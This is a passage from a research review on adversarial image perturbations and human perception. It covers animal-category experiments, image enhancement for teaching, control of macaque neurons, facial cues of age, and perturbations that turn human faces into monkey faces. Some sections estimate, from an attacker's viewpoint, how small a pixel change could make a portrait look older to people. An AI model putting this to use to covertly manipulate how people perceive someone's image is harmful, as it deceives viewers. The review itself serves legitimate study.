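On its own, the 90% result could mean only that the perturbation made the animal unrecognisable, because someone guessing among nine categories would miss the original one 89% of the time. The targeted result rules that out as a full explanation, since guessing would produce the target only 11% of the time. Even 11% is a generous baseline, because on untouched pictures people chose the eight wrong categories 11.6% of the time in total, an average of about 1.5% each.

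In the blended pictures, a distance of 30 covers less than a quarter of the way from one photograph to another, so the target shows only faintly over the original animal, and people ignored it. Perturbations from the adversarially trained network had far more effect at the same distance because they changed the parts of the picture that matter for telling animals apart.

The strength of the training also mattered. With the networks trained at 3 and 10, more than 10% of answers named the target once the distance reached about 9 and 11, respectively. The network trained at 1 did not reach that rate at any distance up to 30. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) reports that even weak adversarial training gives a network interpretable features with little loss of accuracy. Gaziv and colleagues' result suggests that features that look meaningful to a researcher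 may still be too weak to change many people's answers.

When the researchers perturbed photographs from the internet and social media, people chose the target answer 55% of the time, close to the 60% for the main set. When the researchers started from random noise instead, the rate rose to 70%, although many of those pictures did not look convincing. The forced choice probably explains the higher rate, since noise contains no other animal and even a slight hint of the target can determine the answer.

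The effect also persists when people see the images for longer. In the supplementary material, Gaziv and colleagues report that perturbations at a distance of 20 disrupted people's answers about as often when the images were shown for 800 milliseconds as for 200. In Elsayed and colleagues' experiment with ordinary networks, by contrast, the bias towards the target was significant only in fast answers. People were still less sensitive than machines, needing about twice the distance to make as many errors as a separately trained copy of the network.

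### Whether "low-norm" means unnoticed

Gaziv and colleagues call any perturbation up to a distance of 30 "low-norm". Their pictures contain 150,528 colour values, each between 0 and 1, so the distances convert to levels as follows.

| Euclidean distance | Typical change per colour value | What it corresponds to |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 levels | A typical limit in papers on attacks |
| 9 | 6 levels | More than 10% of answers name the target |
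| 30 | 20 levels | About 60% of answers name the target |
| 130 | 85 levels | The usual distance between two natural photographs |

A distance of 30 is therefore small compared with the difference between two unrelated photographs, but ten times the usual size of an attack. The comparison with unrelated photographs is also a poor guide to what people notice, because a Euclidean limit lets an attacker concentrate the change in one place. At a distance of 30, the attacker could alter a 50-by-50-pixel square by almost 90 levels in all three colours, enough to draw an ear or an eye.

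The researchers also treat 30 as small because random noise of that size hardly affects how people name the animal. This point, which the supplement labels a "human perceptual threshold", is a threshold for naming errors. People can still name a dog when the noise is clearly visible.

The experiment did not ask participants whether a picture had been altered, so it did not test visibility. Other evidence suggests that the strongest perturbations were easy to see. At a distance of 30, the typical change is 20 levels, above the 16 at which most of Xu and colleagues' viewers could pick out the perturbed face. At 3 to 8 levels, where careful viewers begin to notice noise on faces, participants still named the target only about 10% of the time. The large effects came from perturbations big enough that comparing the picture with the original would probably have revealed the change.

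People can tell that a picture with static has been altered, but they may see a dog with slightly feline eyes and ears as just an unusual animal. Viewers who don't have the original might therefore be less suspicious of perturbations from adversarially trained models than of equally large ones from ordinary networks, but that would need a detection test.

### Making the correct answer easier to see

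The same method can also make the correct category easier to recognise. *L-WISE* (Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues, 2025) altered photographs of animals to raise an adversarially trained network's score for the correct animal. In the test, 62 people saw the pictures for 17 milliseconds each and chose among 16 kinds of animal. Accuracy rose from 75% on the original photographs to 84% on those altered by a distance of 20, or about 13 levels per colour value. Three standard enhancement tools, including the automatic setting in Adobe Lightroom, had no significant effect on accuracy, although on average they changed the pictures more.

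This is good evidence that the content of the change matters more than its size. It doesn't show that people learn anything true from the perturbations, since a change can make a picture look more like a dog without teaching anyone about dogs. Talbot and colleagues tested whether people do learn from them in a second set of experiments, in which beginners learned to sort photographs into four classes of moth. Some trained on pictures that the network had enhanced, with the enhancement starting at a distance of 8 and tapering off to nothing. In the final test, on unmodified photographs, this group scored 58%, compared with 47% for people who trained on ordinary pictures. On images of skin lesions, also in four classes, the scores were 45% and 38%.

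The enhanced pictures must have drawn attention to features that distinguish the classes, because the benefit carried over to unaltered photographs. On one moth, for example, the network had enlarged the distinctive spots on the wings. But the method can also exaggerate, and at large distances the enhanced harmless moles tended to become smooth, uniform blobs, which hid how varied such moles are.

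### Predicted brain responses and measured ones

Some studies examine how the brain responds rather than what people say. McNeal and Ratan Murty used existing brain scans of four people who had looked at 1,000 photographs to fit models that predict activity in three brain areas, including the fusiform face area, which responds strongly to faces. They then perturbed photographs to raise or lower the predicted activity, but did not measure how people's brains responded to the perturbed photographs.

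With ordinary networks, a barely visible perturbation of a face could push the predicted brain response far outside its normal range, while shuffled noise of the same strength had very little effect. Such perturbations rarely worked on other models, which suggests that they exploited weaknesses of the model and would not affect the brain in the same way. Adversarially trained networks required larger changes, but these worked better on other models and had recognisable content. By the researchers' own description, raising the predicted response of the face area made pictures look more face-like, and lowering it made face-like features less prominent. They did not show the pictures to anyone in a scanner, and they say that new experiments must test the predictions.

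In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) recorded from neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of three macaques, an area at the top of the visual hierarchy for recognising objects. On the first day, they recorded responses to natural photographs and fitted an adversarially trained network to about ten recording sites. Overnight, they calculated changes to the photographs to push activity at those sites in a chosen direction. On the second day, they showed the monkeys the original and perturbed photographs.

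The activity typically moved 2.7 standard deviations in the intended direction, measured against the sites' responses to natural pictures. This is a large change, since four standard deviations cover almost the whole normal range. It was about two and a half times as large as the unintended changes in other directions. The network correctly predicted much of the ranking of directions from easy to hard, but it overestimated how far the activity would move. This is a reason to discount effects that have only been predicted, such as those for the face area.

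The researchers describe these perturbations as nearly imperceptible, judging from looking at them. Their published objective limits the side effects on neural activity but not the change to the picture, so readers can't infer the size of the perturbations from it. They left the effect on perception to future work. A large change in neural activity does not necessarily change what an animal or a person sees, and the researchers suggest that many patterns of activity may correspond to much the same percept.

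The macaque study used only an adversarially trained network, so it can't show that an ordinary one would have done worse. A conference abstract, *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, compares an ordinary network with an adversarially trained version of it. The two predicted monkeys' neural responses to natural photographs almost equally well, but only the adversarially trained network's pictures controlled the neurons precisely, and the difference was large. A related abstract in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium* (2025) describes the pictures from adversarially trained networks as more shape-like and those from other networks as more texture-like. *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* notes that networks that fail at control tend to produce very fine patterns, which the neurons respond to less.

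### Limits of the resemblance

Adversarially trained models share some of people's sensitivities but do not fully match human perception. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) searched for pictures that differ as much as possible while a network still treats them as the same object, then asked 25 people to classify them. When the researchers maximised the difference in colour values, people recognised the adversarially trained network's pictures better than the ordinary network's. When they maximised the difference in the network's deeper layers, which changes properties such as texture and pose, the adversarially trained network's pictures became harder to recognise and its advantage shrank.

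Among the 17 additional classifiers that Reznik and colleagues tested, robustness, measured as accuracy under attack, did not predict agreement with human judgements. They point out that adversarial training constrains a model only on images very close to natural photographs and does not directly specify where category boundaries should lie for images farther away.

### What this predicts for an age model

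None of these experiments measured perceived age, so the following is a prediction. A perturbation that raises an adversarially trained model's age estimate should add recognisable signs of age to a face, such as deeper lines or altered contrast. Viewers should then judge the person to be older, and the shift should be larger than with an equally large perturbation from an ordinary age model.

The closest existing example on faces involves a different kind of network. *The Perception-Robustness Tradeoff in Deterministic Image Restoration* (2023) describes an attack on GFPGAN, which restores damaged photographs of faces. The attack perturbed the input so that an age classifier would put the restored face in its oldest group, 70 and over, and some of the restored faces had wrinkles. This shows that raising an age score can produce familiar signs of age when something in the system keeps the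 output looking like a face. However, the wrinkles were in the network's output, not in the perturbed input, and the paper illustrates the attack with the 12 results that a second age model rated oldest.

Moving a robust model's estimate should also take a larger perturbation. In the earlier linear example, 2 levels per colour value added 23 years. If adversarial training reduced the total size of the weights to a tenth, 2 levels would add only 2.3 years, and an attacker would need about 20 levels to add 23. People would probably notice a 20-level change. Shifting the age people perceive by two or three years might take much less, since it is a smaller change than turning a dog into a cat, but the animal experiments don't show how much less.

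The prediction could fail because of the training data. Adversarial training discourages a model from using faint cues, but not conspicuous cues that happen to correlate with age in a particular dataset. If the older people in the training photographs wear glasses more often, or their pictures are more faded, the perturbation might draw the rim of a lens or wash out the colours. Viewers would see the change without necessarily thinking the person looked older.

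Testing the prediction on faces would also require a different control from the left-to-right mirroring that Veerabadran and colleagues used. A face seen from the front is nearly symmetrical, so mirrored wrinkles would still land beside the eyes and mouth and could age the face almost as much. Turning the perturbation upside down would move these marks to places where they no longer look like wrinkles.

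## Which image cues make a face look older, and how little they need to change

A perturbation can make a person look older only by changing something that viewers use to judge age. Psychologists have identified several such cues by editing photographs of faces and asking people how old the person looks. They didn't use a model to compute these edits, but some of the edits change the picture by only a few colour levels, so they suggest what a perturbation could achieve if it happened to change one of these cues.

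Ageing changes both the shape of a face and its surface. In *Adaptation and the perception of facial age*, O'Neil and Webster (2011) varied the two independently on a computer-generated male face, setting each to ages from 15 to 65 years. Ten people estimated the age of all 121 combinations. Surface accounted for about 84% of the variation in the estimates and shape for about 9%. The surface setting also altered the shape of small features such as the eyes and lips, so the two effects were not completely separated.

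Real faces show a similar mixture of cues. *Why Some Women Look Young for Their Age* compared photographs of Danish twin sisters aged 59 to 81, each judged by an average of about 71 people. Some women looked considerably older or younger than their twin. Averaged images of the pairs that differed most showed differences in skin colour, skin surface, lip size and the fold between nose and mouth.

It matters that surface cues dominate, because a perturbation that limits how much each pixel can change can hardly alter shape. Moving the edge of a jaw by one pixel against a dark background changes the values along that edge by the full difference between skin and background, which may be 100 levels, while changing the tone of a cheek requires a much smaller change to each pixel.

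### Contrast between the features and the skin

Eyebrows, eyes and lips stand out less from the surrounding skin as people age. Porcheron, Mauger and Russell (2013), in *Aspects of Facial Contrast Decrease with Age*, measured this in 289 white French women aged 20 to 69, using the formula

contrast = (skin − feature) / (skin + feature)

where both terms are average values on a scale from 0 to 255. If the skin has a lightness of 180 and the eyebrow 120, the contrast is 60/300, or 0.2. If the eyebrow fades to 140, the contrast drops to 0.125. The lightness contrast of the eyebrows fell most clearly with age (a correlation of −0.50). The redness of the lips relative to the skin also fell, as did the colour contrast around the eyes.

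To test whether viewers use this cue, the researchers edited only the features of 30 faces, making one version of each with more contrast than the original and one with less. When 21 students saw the two versions side by side, they chose the high-contrast one as younger on 93% of trials. Another 81 people estimated the age of each version separately, with 60 other faces in between. In the two analyses of their estimates, the high-contrast versions looked only 1.1 and 1.3 years younger than the low-contrast ones. The original's contrast was between the two, so each version probably differed from it by around 0.6 years in apparent age.

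Porcheron and colleagues explain the gap between the two results by the number of cues available. In a side-by-side comparison, wrinkles, sagging and everything else are identical, so people can judge only by contrast. Someone looking at a single face can also use all the other cues, which haven't changed. Some participants may also have recognised a face from earlier and repeated their previous answer, which would make the measured difference in years too small.

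The two results allow a rare check on how forced choices translate into years. A rate of 93% corresponds to a d′ of about 2.1. Multiplying that by a spread of 4 years between viewers would suggest a difference of more than 8 years, about seven times what people reported. If the same ratio held for the 52% that Veerabadran and colleagues measured with objects, an equally strong effect on age would be about two weeks, rather than the three or four months this calculation would give. The ratio comes from one experiment with two different groups of viewers, so it is only a rough guide, but it is a strong reason not to treat a high forced-choice percentage as a large shift in perceived age.

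Facial contrast works as an age cue beyond white French women. In *Facial Contrast Is a Cross-Cultural Cue for Perceiving Age*, Porcheron, Mauger and colleagues (2017) edited 92 faces of French, Chinese, Latin American and black South African women in the same way and showed the pairs to 108 French and 74 Chinese participants. Participants chose the high-contrast version as younger on 79.2% of trials. The rate varied little, from 76.5% for Chinese participants judging Latin American faces to 82.3% for French participants judging South African ones. Three of the eight researchers, including the first author, worked for the cosmetics company Chanel, which has an interest in the idea that make-up makes women look younger, but the effect is large enough that this gives little reason to doubt it.

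In the 2017 paper, the researchers changed the lightness of the eyebrows by 11 to 19 steps on average, depending on the group, and that of the eyes by 8 to 11. The colour edits were smaller, at 2 to 5 steps. A lightness step is roughly one level in each of red, green and blue. For a typical lip colour, making the lips 4 steps redder raises red by about 6 levels and lowers green by about 3. Making the area around the eyes 5 steps yellower lowers blue by about 8.

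The researchers chose the edits to change apparent age as much as possible while the face still looked natural, and they did not test weaker ones, so these sizes can't be taken as the minimum needed. They also edited all the features together, so the results don't show how much of the effect came from the subtle colour changes and how much from the larger changes to the eyebrows.

### Wrinkles and blemishes

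Wrinkles have a larger effect than contrast. Porcheron and colleagues cite a study in which digitally removing all the wrinkles from the faces of people in their sixties made them look 3.6 years younger. They also cite figures showing that patients looked 2.5 years younger after laser treatment of the skin and 4.6 years younger after a complete facelift. If surgery that removes both wrinkles and sagging makes a face look less than five years younger, a faint perturbation is unlikely to have a larger effect.

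Partial changes to wrinkles also shift age judgements. Seubert, Gregory and colleagues (2014), in *Odor Valence Linearly Modulates Attractiveness, but Not Age Assessment*, strengthened or weakened the wrinkles and blemishes on eight women's faces, at two levels in each direction. Age ratings from 18 participants rose steadily as these got stronger. The experiment was mainly about smells, which had no consistent effect on age ratings. However, on each trial participants first saw the original face and had to say whether the edited one looked older or younger, so after answering "older" they may have felt obliged to give a higher age.

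New lines probably matter most on smooth skin. Ganel and Goodale (2021), in *The effect of smiling on the perceived age*, found that smiling makes adults aged 20 to 39 look older, probably because it creases the skin around the eyes. The effect disappeared for people aged 60 to 79, who have such lines even when they aren't smiling. Among people aged 40 to 59, it appeared only for men, whose smiles produced more prominent wrinkles than women's.

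### A faint pattern over the whole face

The edit most like a perturbation is a random pattern laid over the entire face. In *Fourier Power Spectrum Characteristics of Face Photographs*, Menzel, Hayn-Leichsenring and colleagues (2015) made patterns with different balances of coarse and fine detail. They describe this balance by the slope of the power spectrum, which is how quickly the strength of the detail falls as the detail gets finer. A pattern with a slope of 0 looks like television static, one with a slope of −4 looks like soft clouds, and one with a slope of −2, which is typical of photographs of natural scenes, has blotches of every size.

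The researchers blended each pattern into greyscale photographs of 120 men and women at 15% opacity. For the control, they blended in plain mid-grey at the same opacity. This is a good control because it washes out the face a little, as any 15% overlay does, without adding a pattern. Twenty-one students saw each picture for 0.8 seconds and marked the person's age on a scale from 0 to 100.

Faces with the pattern of slope −2 looked 1.19 years older on average than the same faces with the grey overlay. Patterns with slopes of −4, −1 and 0 had no effect. For young women's faces the difference was 1.76 years, but the effect did not differ significantly between groups of faces, so there is no good evidence that it is stronger for young women's faces.

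The pattern contributed at most 19 levels in either direction, or 15% of half the 0–255 range. At a typical point, it probably contributed only 4 or 5, because random patterns scaled to the full range contain few extreme values. That is within the range where careful viewers begin to notice calculated noise on faces. Menzel and colleagues call the differences between their pictures subtle, but did not ask participants whether they noticed anything.

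Menzel and colleagues suggest that the −2 pattern affected perceived age by making the skin look dappled and unhealthy. Viewers do not seem to have responded to the picture's overall balance of coarse and fine detail, since the −1 and 0 patterns changed that balance more than the −2 pattern did without affecting perceived age. The −2 pattern also made the faces less attractive, mainly the young ones.

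These patterns were made without a model, so a random disturbance of the right coarseness can add about a year to how old a face looks. This is another reason to include flipped controls in experiments on perceived age.

Static did not make faces look older, which suggests that the very fine noise from attacks on ordinary networks would not either. However, participants sat a metre from the screen, so the finest grain was probably too small for them to see.

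Another experiment supports the idea that viewers make little use of the finest detail. In *Neural correlates of cognitive aging during the perception of facial age*, Komes, Schweinberger and Wiese (2015) asked 48 people to sort faces into young (about 22) and old (about 77) as quickly as possible. The researchers blurred some pictures to remove detail finer than 30 light-dark cycles across the image, or about one cycle per six pixels. This did not slow people down, but a limit of 20 cycles slowed younger participants slightly and a limit of 10 slowed them a lot. The 55-year gap between the groups made the task easy, though, and finer detail might still help people tell a face of 40 from one of 42.

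Komes and colleagues also cite earlier work in which blurring did not make estimates of exact age less accurate. Viewers apparently switch to whatever cues remain. A perturbation may therefore shift age estimates more by adding a misleading cue than by hiding a real one.

### What makes age judgements unstable

The faces someone has just seen affect how old the next one looks. In a second experiment, O'Neil and Webster had six people, one of them an author, look at a young or an old face for 90 seconds and then judge a series of intermediate faces as "young" or "old". The intermediate faces looked younger after the old face and older after the young one. For some viewers the shift was so strong that every face in the series looked young. The effect also appeared with realistic averaged photographs and when the test face was half the size of the first one, and it partly carried over between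 men's and women's faces.

This adaptation could distort an experiment that shows all the "older" perturbations in one block, since the faces would gradually come to look younger, masking part of the effect. Showing the versions in random order prevents this. The researchers measured the shift as a position in the series of blended faces, so its size in years is unknown.

Judgements near a legal age limit are unreliable even without manipulation. In *Face inversion effect and exposure duration on age classification accuracy*, Attard-Johnson, Clifton and Estudillo (2025) asked students whether the people in 32 photographs were over or under 18. The people were aged 14 to 21, and none was 18. Participants were right about 73% of the time when the faces were upright, and about 10 percentage points less often when they were upside down. That was true both for the 47 participants who could answer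 at any time and for the 49 who had to wait until the face disappeared.

Turning a face upside down makes the layout of its features harder to take in but doesn't change its skin tone or texture. Accuracy dropped when the faces were upside down, which suggests that people judge teenagers' ages partly by layout and shape. An earlier study that asked for ages in years found no drop. Attard-Johnson and colleagues suggest that the difference may be due to the task or to the age of the faces, since the skull and the distribution of fat change most before about 20, while wrinkles and skin tone matter more later. If the age of the faces explains it, perceived age is hardest to shift with a faint perturbation when the face is around 13 or 18. The contrast experiments didn't test this, since none of their faces was younger than 20.

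Viewing time has a limited effect on accuracy. The participants who had to wait before answering were 9.6 points more accurate after two seconds than after a quarter of a second, but those who could answer early were not significantly more accurate with the longer display. *Facial age estimation at a glance* (Attard, Leong and Estudillo, 2026) found that people can estimate age roughly from a face shown for 0.1 seconds and do only slightly better with one or three seconds. Very short displays, like those Elsayed and colleagues used for objects, would therefore still produce meaningful age estimates.

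Age estimates also differ between viewers by more than most of these edits shift them. In the 2013 contrast study, men's estimates for the same faces were 1.9 years higher than those of women of the same age, a larger difference than the one between the high-contrast and low-contrast versions. This did not distort the result, because every participant judged both versions.

### Edits that change first impressions

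People agree relatively well on how old a face looks. In *Deep models of superficial face judgments*, Peterson, Uddenberg and colleagues (2022) collected 1,020,000 ratings of 1,004 artificial faces on 34 attributes, including age, trustworthiness, dominance and attractiveness. At least 30 people rated each face on each attribute. Using more ratings per face improved their model's predictions for almost every attribute, but not for age or femininity, on which people disagree less.

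Their model starts from an image generator that draws each face from a list of 512 numbers, z. It predicts the average rating as a weighted sum:

rating = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + w₅₁₂z₅₁₂

The researchers make a face look more trustworthy by adding a multiple of the trustworthiness weights to z, the generator's input, and generating the face again. This resembles an attack on a linear classifier, except that it changes z instead of the image's colour values. The result still looks like a face, but its smile, gaze or shape may be different.

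Peterson and colleagues tested these edits in 20 experiments with 1,000 people, covering ten attributes on both artificial and real faces. They set each face to the average for the attribute, or to half a standard deviation above or below it. Participants saw one face at a time, so they could not compare versions side by side. Their ratings followed the edits for every attribute, including age and trustworthiness, except familiarity on real faces. The statistical tests compared 50 different faces in each experiment, which is good evidence that the edits would work on other faces. Most of the raters were white Americans, so impressions may differ elsewhere.

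Editing a face to change one impression often changes another. Ratings of trustworthiness and dominance had a correlation of −0.81, and making a face look smarter sometimes added glasses. The researchers can keep a second attribute's predicted rating constant by subtracting the part of the first attribute's weights that overlaps with the second's. An attacker would need a similar correction to change how old someone looks without also changing how attractive or trustworthy they look.

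Roygaga, Krinsky and colleagues (2023) had more mixed results in *Subjective Face Transform using Human First Impressions*, where they tried to change impressions while preserving the person's identity. They showed 54 participants pairs of original and edited faces, and counted an edit as successful if most of those who judged the pair saw the intended change.

| Attribute and type of face | Intended change | Opposite change | No visible difference | No majority |
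|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness, real | 52% | 24% | 10% | 14% |
| Trustworthiness, artificial | 48% | 11% | 16% | 25% |
| Dominance, real | 67% | 14% | 10% | 9% |
| Dominance, artificial | 58% | 25% | 6% | 11% |
| Attractiveness, real | 65% | 18% | 8% | 9% |
| Attractiveness, artificial | 66% | 24% | 3% | 7% |

Of the pairs where a majority saw a change in either direction, 68% to 83% showed the intended one. Even visible edits that could alter the whole face often failed or had the opposite effect. Early versions also made people look younger when the aim was to make them look more trustworthy or less dominant. Roygaga and colleagues suspected that photographs of children in the training data caused this, and the side effect weakened when they trained on adults only.

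In a second test, participants thought the edited picture still showed the same person in 86% of pairs when the edit targeted trustworthiness, but only 60% when it targeted dominance. Changing pixels by a few levels would preserve identity much better, but it can't widen a smile or lower the brows, so its effect on first impressions is likely to be much weaker.

### What a change of a few levels can reach

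The table compares the age cues with a perturbation limited to 8 levels, the upper end of the range in which careful viewers begin to notice noise.

| Cue | Size of the edit | Difference in perceived age | Within reach at ε = 8? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of lips and eyes | About 3 to 8 levels | 1.1 to 1.3 years, together with lightness | Mostly |
| Lightness of eyebrows and eyes | About 8 to 19 levels | 1.1 to 1.3 years, together with colour | About half |
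| Blotchy pattern on the skin | Typically 4 or 5 levels, at most 19 | 1.2 years | Mostly |
| All wrinkles removed | Not reported in levels | 3.6 years | Only faint lines |
| Shape of the face | Often tens of levels along edges | Small in adults | No |

If the effects shrink in proportion to the edits and add together, a change designed by hand could make an adult look perhaps one to two years older at ε = 8. Most of that would come from the blotchy pattern. Faint new wrinkles might add a little, since a line 8 levels darker than its surroundings would show on a smooth cheek. At ε = 2, the estimate falls to about half a year, or to nothing if viewers ignore changes they can barely see. No experiment has tested edits that small.

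A perturbation calculated from a model would reach these figures only if the model used the same cues as people do. Adversarially trained models are more likely to do this than ordinary ones.

Making someone look younger is harder under the same limit. Raising the contrast of the features does make a face look younger, but a crease 30 levels darker than the surrounding skin would still be 22 levels darker after the largest permitted change, and smooth skin has no blotches to remove.

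## Experiments that perturb faces and ask people what they see

No one appears to have published an experiment that perturbs faces to mislead a model of age, gender or a trait such as trustworthiness, and then asks people to judge that same attribute. It is therefore still unknown whether a perturbation would make the woman in the portrait look older to people. The closest experiments changed other things about a face, such as its species or expression, or changed the output of a model that restores damaged photographs.

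### Attribute perturbations without questions about the attribute

Yang and colleagues perturbed face images against models that predict gender, age and race, then recruited 30 volunteers, ten of them doctoral students in computer vision. The volunteers compared the altered faces with the originals and rated from 1 to 10 how natural each one looked and how much of the original information it kept. A face that looked ten years older might have scored badly on both, but the ratings would not show whether the volunteers thought it looked older, younger or just noisy.

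Privacy researchers have little reason to ask people directly about age or gender. They want the classifier to fail while friends still see the same person, so a shift in people's judgement would be a defect. Yang and colleagues write that gender remains visible to the human eye in their pictures, which they accept because their aim is to stop automated extraction. *Gender Privacy* (2018), which also concerns hiding gender from classifiers, warns that if a person can still tell the gender of a perturbed face, the information must still be in the picture, so some other classifier could in principle recover it.

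People's judgements of gender survive large changes to a photograph that are not aimed at gender. In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025), researchers strongly altered the colour, lighting, objects or background of 200 photographs and asked people to name the gender of the individuals shown. The answers matched the original labels at least 99.5% of the time. This is weak evidence about perturbations that are aimed at gender. Most people's gender is also so obvious in a photograph that a slight influence would not change anyone's answer.

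Roygaga and colleagues found that edits that visibly alter a face can change how trustworthy or dominant it looks, but these edits are much larger than adversarial perturbations.

### Turning a human face into a monkey face

In the most detailed experiment on perturbed faces, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (*Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, 2020) altered photographs of human faces to look like monkey faces, and monkey faces to look human. They also tried to make people see a human face in random noise.

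The researchers used 224-by-224-pixel greyscale images and tested ten evenly spaced sizes of change, from a mean squared error (MSE) of 200 to 800, or typical changes of 14 to 28 levels per pixel. The MSE between a human face and the most similar of 250 monkey faces averaged 2,800, so even the largest change was much smaller than the change from swapping one face for the other.

Yuan and colleagues call the smallest change barely perceptible but did not run a detection test. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, viewers with the original beside them picked out the perturbed face 88% of the time at ε = 16, so many viewers could probably have seen a change of 14 levels in a side-by-side comparison.

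The researchers compared several ways of turning a human face into a monkey face:

- **Blending** mixes the human face with the most similar monkey face. Each pixel becomes (1 − λ) times the human value plus λ times the monkey value, where λ sets the size of the change.
- **Aligned blending** first shifts, rotates and stretches the monkey face to fit the human one better.
- **CycleGAN blending** uses a network that has learned to redraw human faces as monkey faces. The researchers mixed each original with its redrawn version.
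- **Ordinary networks** provide the standard adversarial attack. The researchers calculated each perturbation on 14 image classifiers together, to raise their score for "monkey".
- **The neuron model** predicts how cells in a monkey's brain would respond to a picture. The researchers changed the human face until the predicted responses resembled those to real monkey faces.

To build the neuron model, they recorded 22 neurons in a face-selective area of one monkey's brain while it looked at about 1,000 pictures of objects. They then fitted a linear formula that predicts each neuron's response from the last convolutional layer of an ordinary image classifier. The attack minimises

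L = ‖M(x′) − P‖² + V(x′)

M(x′) is the predicted response of the 22 neurons to the altered picture, P is their average response to monkey faces, and V is the picture's total variation, which penalises fine-grained noise. Yuan and colleagues call this a grey-box attack because the attacker knows a small part of what happens inside the viewer. They tried four variants, which either matched the whole response pattern or drove a single neuron, each with two ways of limiting the size of the change.

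The neuron model was only moderately accurate. Yuan and colleagues write in one place that it explained around 40% of the variation in responses to new pictures, but in another that its predictions had a correlation of 0.4 with the real responses, which would normally mean it explained only 16% of the variation.

### What the neurons and the people did

The researchers showed the altered faces to two monkeys for a tenth of a second each and recorded from face-selective neurons. They trained a simple classifier to tell human faces from monkey faces using only these neural responses, and it was right about 98% of the time on unaltered pictures. They counted an alteration as a success if the classifier labelled the altered human face as a monkey.

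By this measure, the most successful method for human faces was CycleGAN blending, which reached 21% at the largest size. The neuron model reached 19% and plain blending 10%. However, an upside-down copy of the CycleGAN change succeeded 16% of the time, and the difference from 21% was not statistically significant. Changes in the reverse direction, from monkey to human, succeeded up to 69% of the time, but so many blurred and noisy control pictures also succeeded that the researchers drew no conclusions from these results.

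People gave much clearer results. Online participants saw each picture for 1 or 1.5 seconds (the paper gives both figures) and pressed a key for "human face" or "monkey face". Half the pictures were unaltered, and the researchers kept only participants who classified more than 95% of these correctly. Four or five people judged each altered picture.

At the largest perturbation size, participants labelled 64% of the human faces altered with the neuron model as monkeys. The rates for the model's four variants ranged from about 46% to 65%, all higher than those for the other methods. CycleGAN blending, which did best on the neural measure, was much less effective on people. The 21% measured from the monkeys' neurons is therefore a poor predictor of how much people's judgements changed.

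Because people had only two answers to choose from, they might have answered "monkey" to mean "not quite human". Dujmović and colleagues showed that the choice of answers offered can account for much of the apparent agreement between people and machines. The controls weaken this objection here, because blurred, scrambled and noisy human faces also looked odd, but even the most effective of these changes made people answer "monkey" only 14% of the time.

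Perturbations calculated on the 14 ordinary networks had essentially no effect on people, even at 28 levels, where the change was easy to see. These perturbations were subject to the same penalty on fine-grained noise, so smoothness alone cannot explain why the neuron model did better. The brain recordings may have made the difference. The goal may also have mattered, because matching a whole pattern of responses is more demanding than raising the score for one category. The researchers did not test a version that matched the network's own features without recordings.

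Most of the human faces altered with the neuron model also fooled the 14 classifiers, with success rates of 80% to 100% at every perturbation size, although the attack did not target the classifiers' "monkey" score. The neuron-model changes therefore affected both people and classifiers, whereas changes designed for classifiers did not affect people.

The researchers estimated how large a change had to be to succeed on half of the pictures. For people, the table shows results from the most effective method, and for machines, from the attack on ordinary networks.

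| Change | MSE for people | Typical change | MSE for networks | Typical change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human face to monkey face | 750 | 27 levels | 2.1 | 1.4 levels |
| Monkey face to human face | 550 | 23 levels | 4.3 | 2.1 levels |
| Noise to human face | 70 | 8 levels | 5,310 | 73 levels |

Yuan and colleagues say the networks' thresholds in the first two rows are more than 100 times lower than people's. That ratio is for the MSE, which squares each change. Measured in colour levels, the changes people needed were about 11 to 19 times as large as those the networks needed. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference between human and machine vision, because an attacker can work directly on a network but has to use a rough substitute for a person.

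The last row shows the opposite pattern, with people readily seeing a face in noise and networks needing a very large change. The comparison is not quite equal, because people only chose between "face" and "non-face", while the networks had to rank "human face" above about 1,000 other categories. The figure of 70 is also an extrapolation below the smallest size tested. Still, nothing in the noise competes with a faint face, whereas a clearly visible human mouth competes with a faint monkey muzzle. Adding signs of age to a portrait is more like the second case, because the original face still shows how old the person is.

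Perturbations from adversarially trained models may affect people's answers more, for their size, than those from the neuron model. In Gaziv and colleagues' experiment, changes of about 20 levels made people choose the target animal around 60% of the time from nine options. Perturbations from the neuron model needed 28 levels to reach 64% with two options. These results are only roughly comparable because the pictures and viewing times differed, and nobody has run both methods on the same faces.

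### An earlier version with smaller changes

The first version of the paper, *Adversarial images for the primate brain* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2020), describes smaller changes, with an MSE of 55 to 100, or about 7 to 10 levels. The researchers again used a model of neurons to make human faces resemble monkey faces. Only 5% of the pictures were altered faces, so that participants would not develop a special strategy for them. Of the 73 people who finished the task, the researchers analysed responses only from the 40 who had classified more than 95% of the unaltered pictures correctly.

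At the largest perturbation size, people called the altered faces monkeys 24% of the time. They made the same mistake on 3% of unaltered faces and on 2% to 6% of the controls, which included perturbations from an ordinary network and blends with monkey faces. The researchers had noticed that the neuron model tended to widen the mouth and narrow the nose, so as another control they made similar edits by hand in Photoshop. These edits fooled very few people.

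This is the best evidence that a change near the limit of visibility can alter what people see in a face. At 10 levels, the change is just above the 3 to 8 levels at which careful viewers begin to notice noise. But only four people saw each size of change, and nobody tested whether they could tell that the faces had been altered.

The results in the two versions of the paper also agree poorly. In the first version, the neural measure classified between 32% and 38% of the altered faces as monkeys at an MSE of 100. In the later version, the corresponding figure was 19% at an MSE of 800. The researchers changed the neuron model and the method of calculation between versions, so the results are not strictly comparable. The later version deserves more weight because it compares more methods and includes more controls, but it did not test any changes as small as those in the first.

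In the first version, two trained monkeys also sorted the pictures on a touchscreen. The first chose "monkey" for 56% of the altered human faces, and the second for 46%. The researchers then trained the second monkey for a month, rewarding it for giving the original category. Its error rate on altered faces it had not trained on fell from 48% to 27% after a week and to 10% by the end of the month. If people learn in the same way, those who regularly see such pictures may be harder to mislead than the participants in a short experiment, but this evidence comes from one animal.

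### Why a naming task can miss a small bias

In this experiment, perturbations from ordinary networks had essentially no effect on people at 28 levels, yet Veerabadran and colleagues measured a bias at 2 levels. Using faces instead of objects may explain part of the difference. The two tasks also differ so much in sensitivity that both results could be right.

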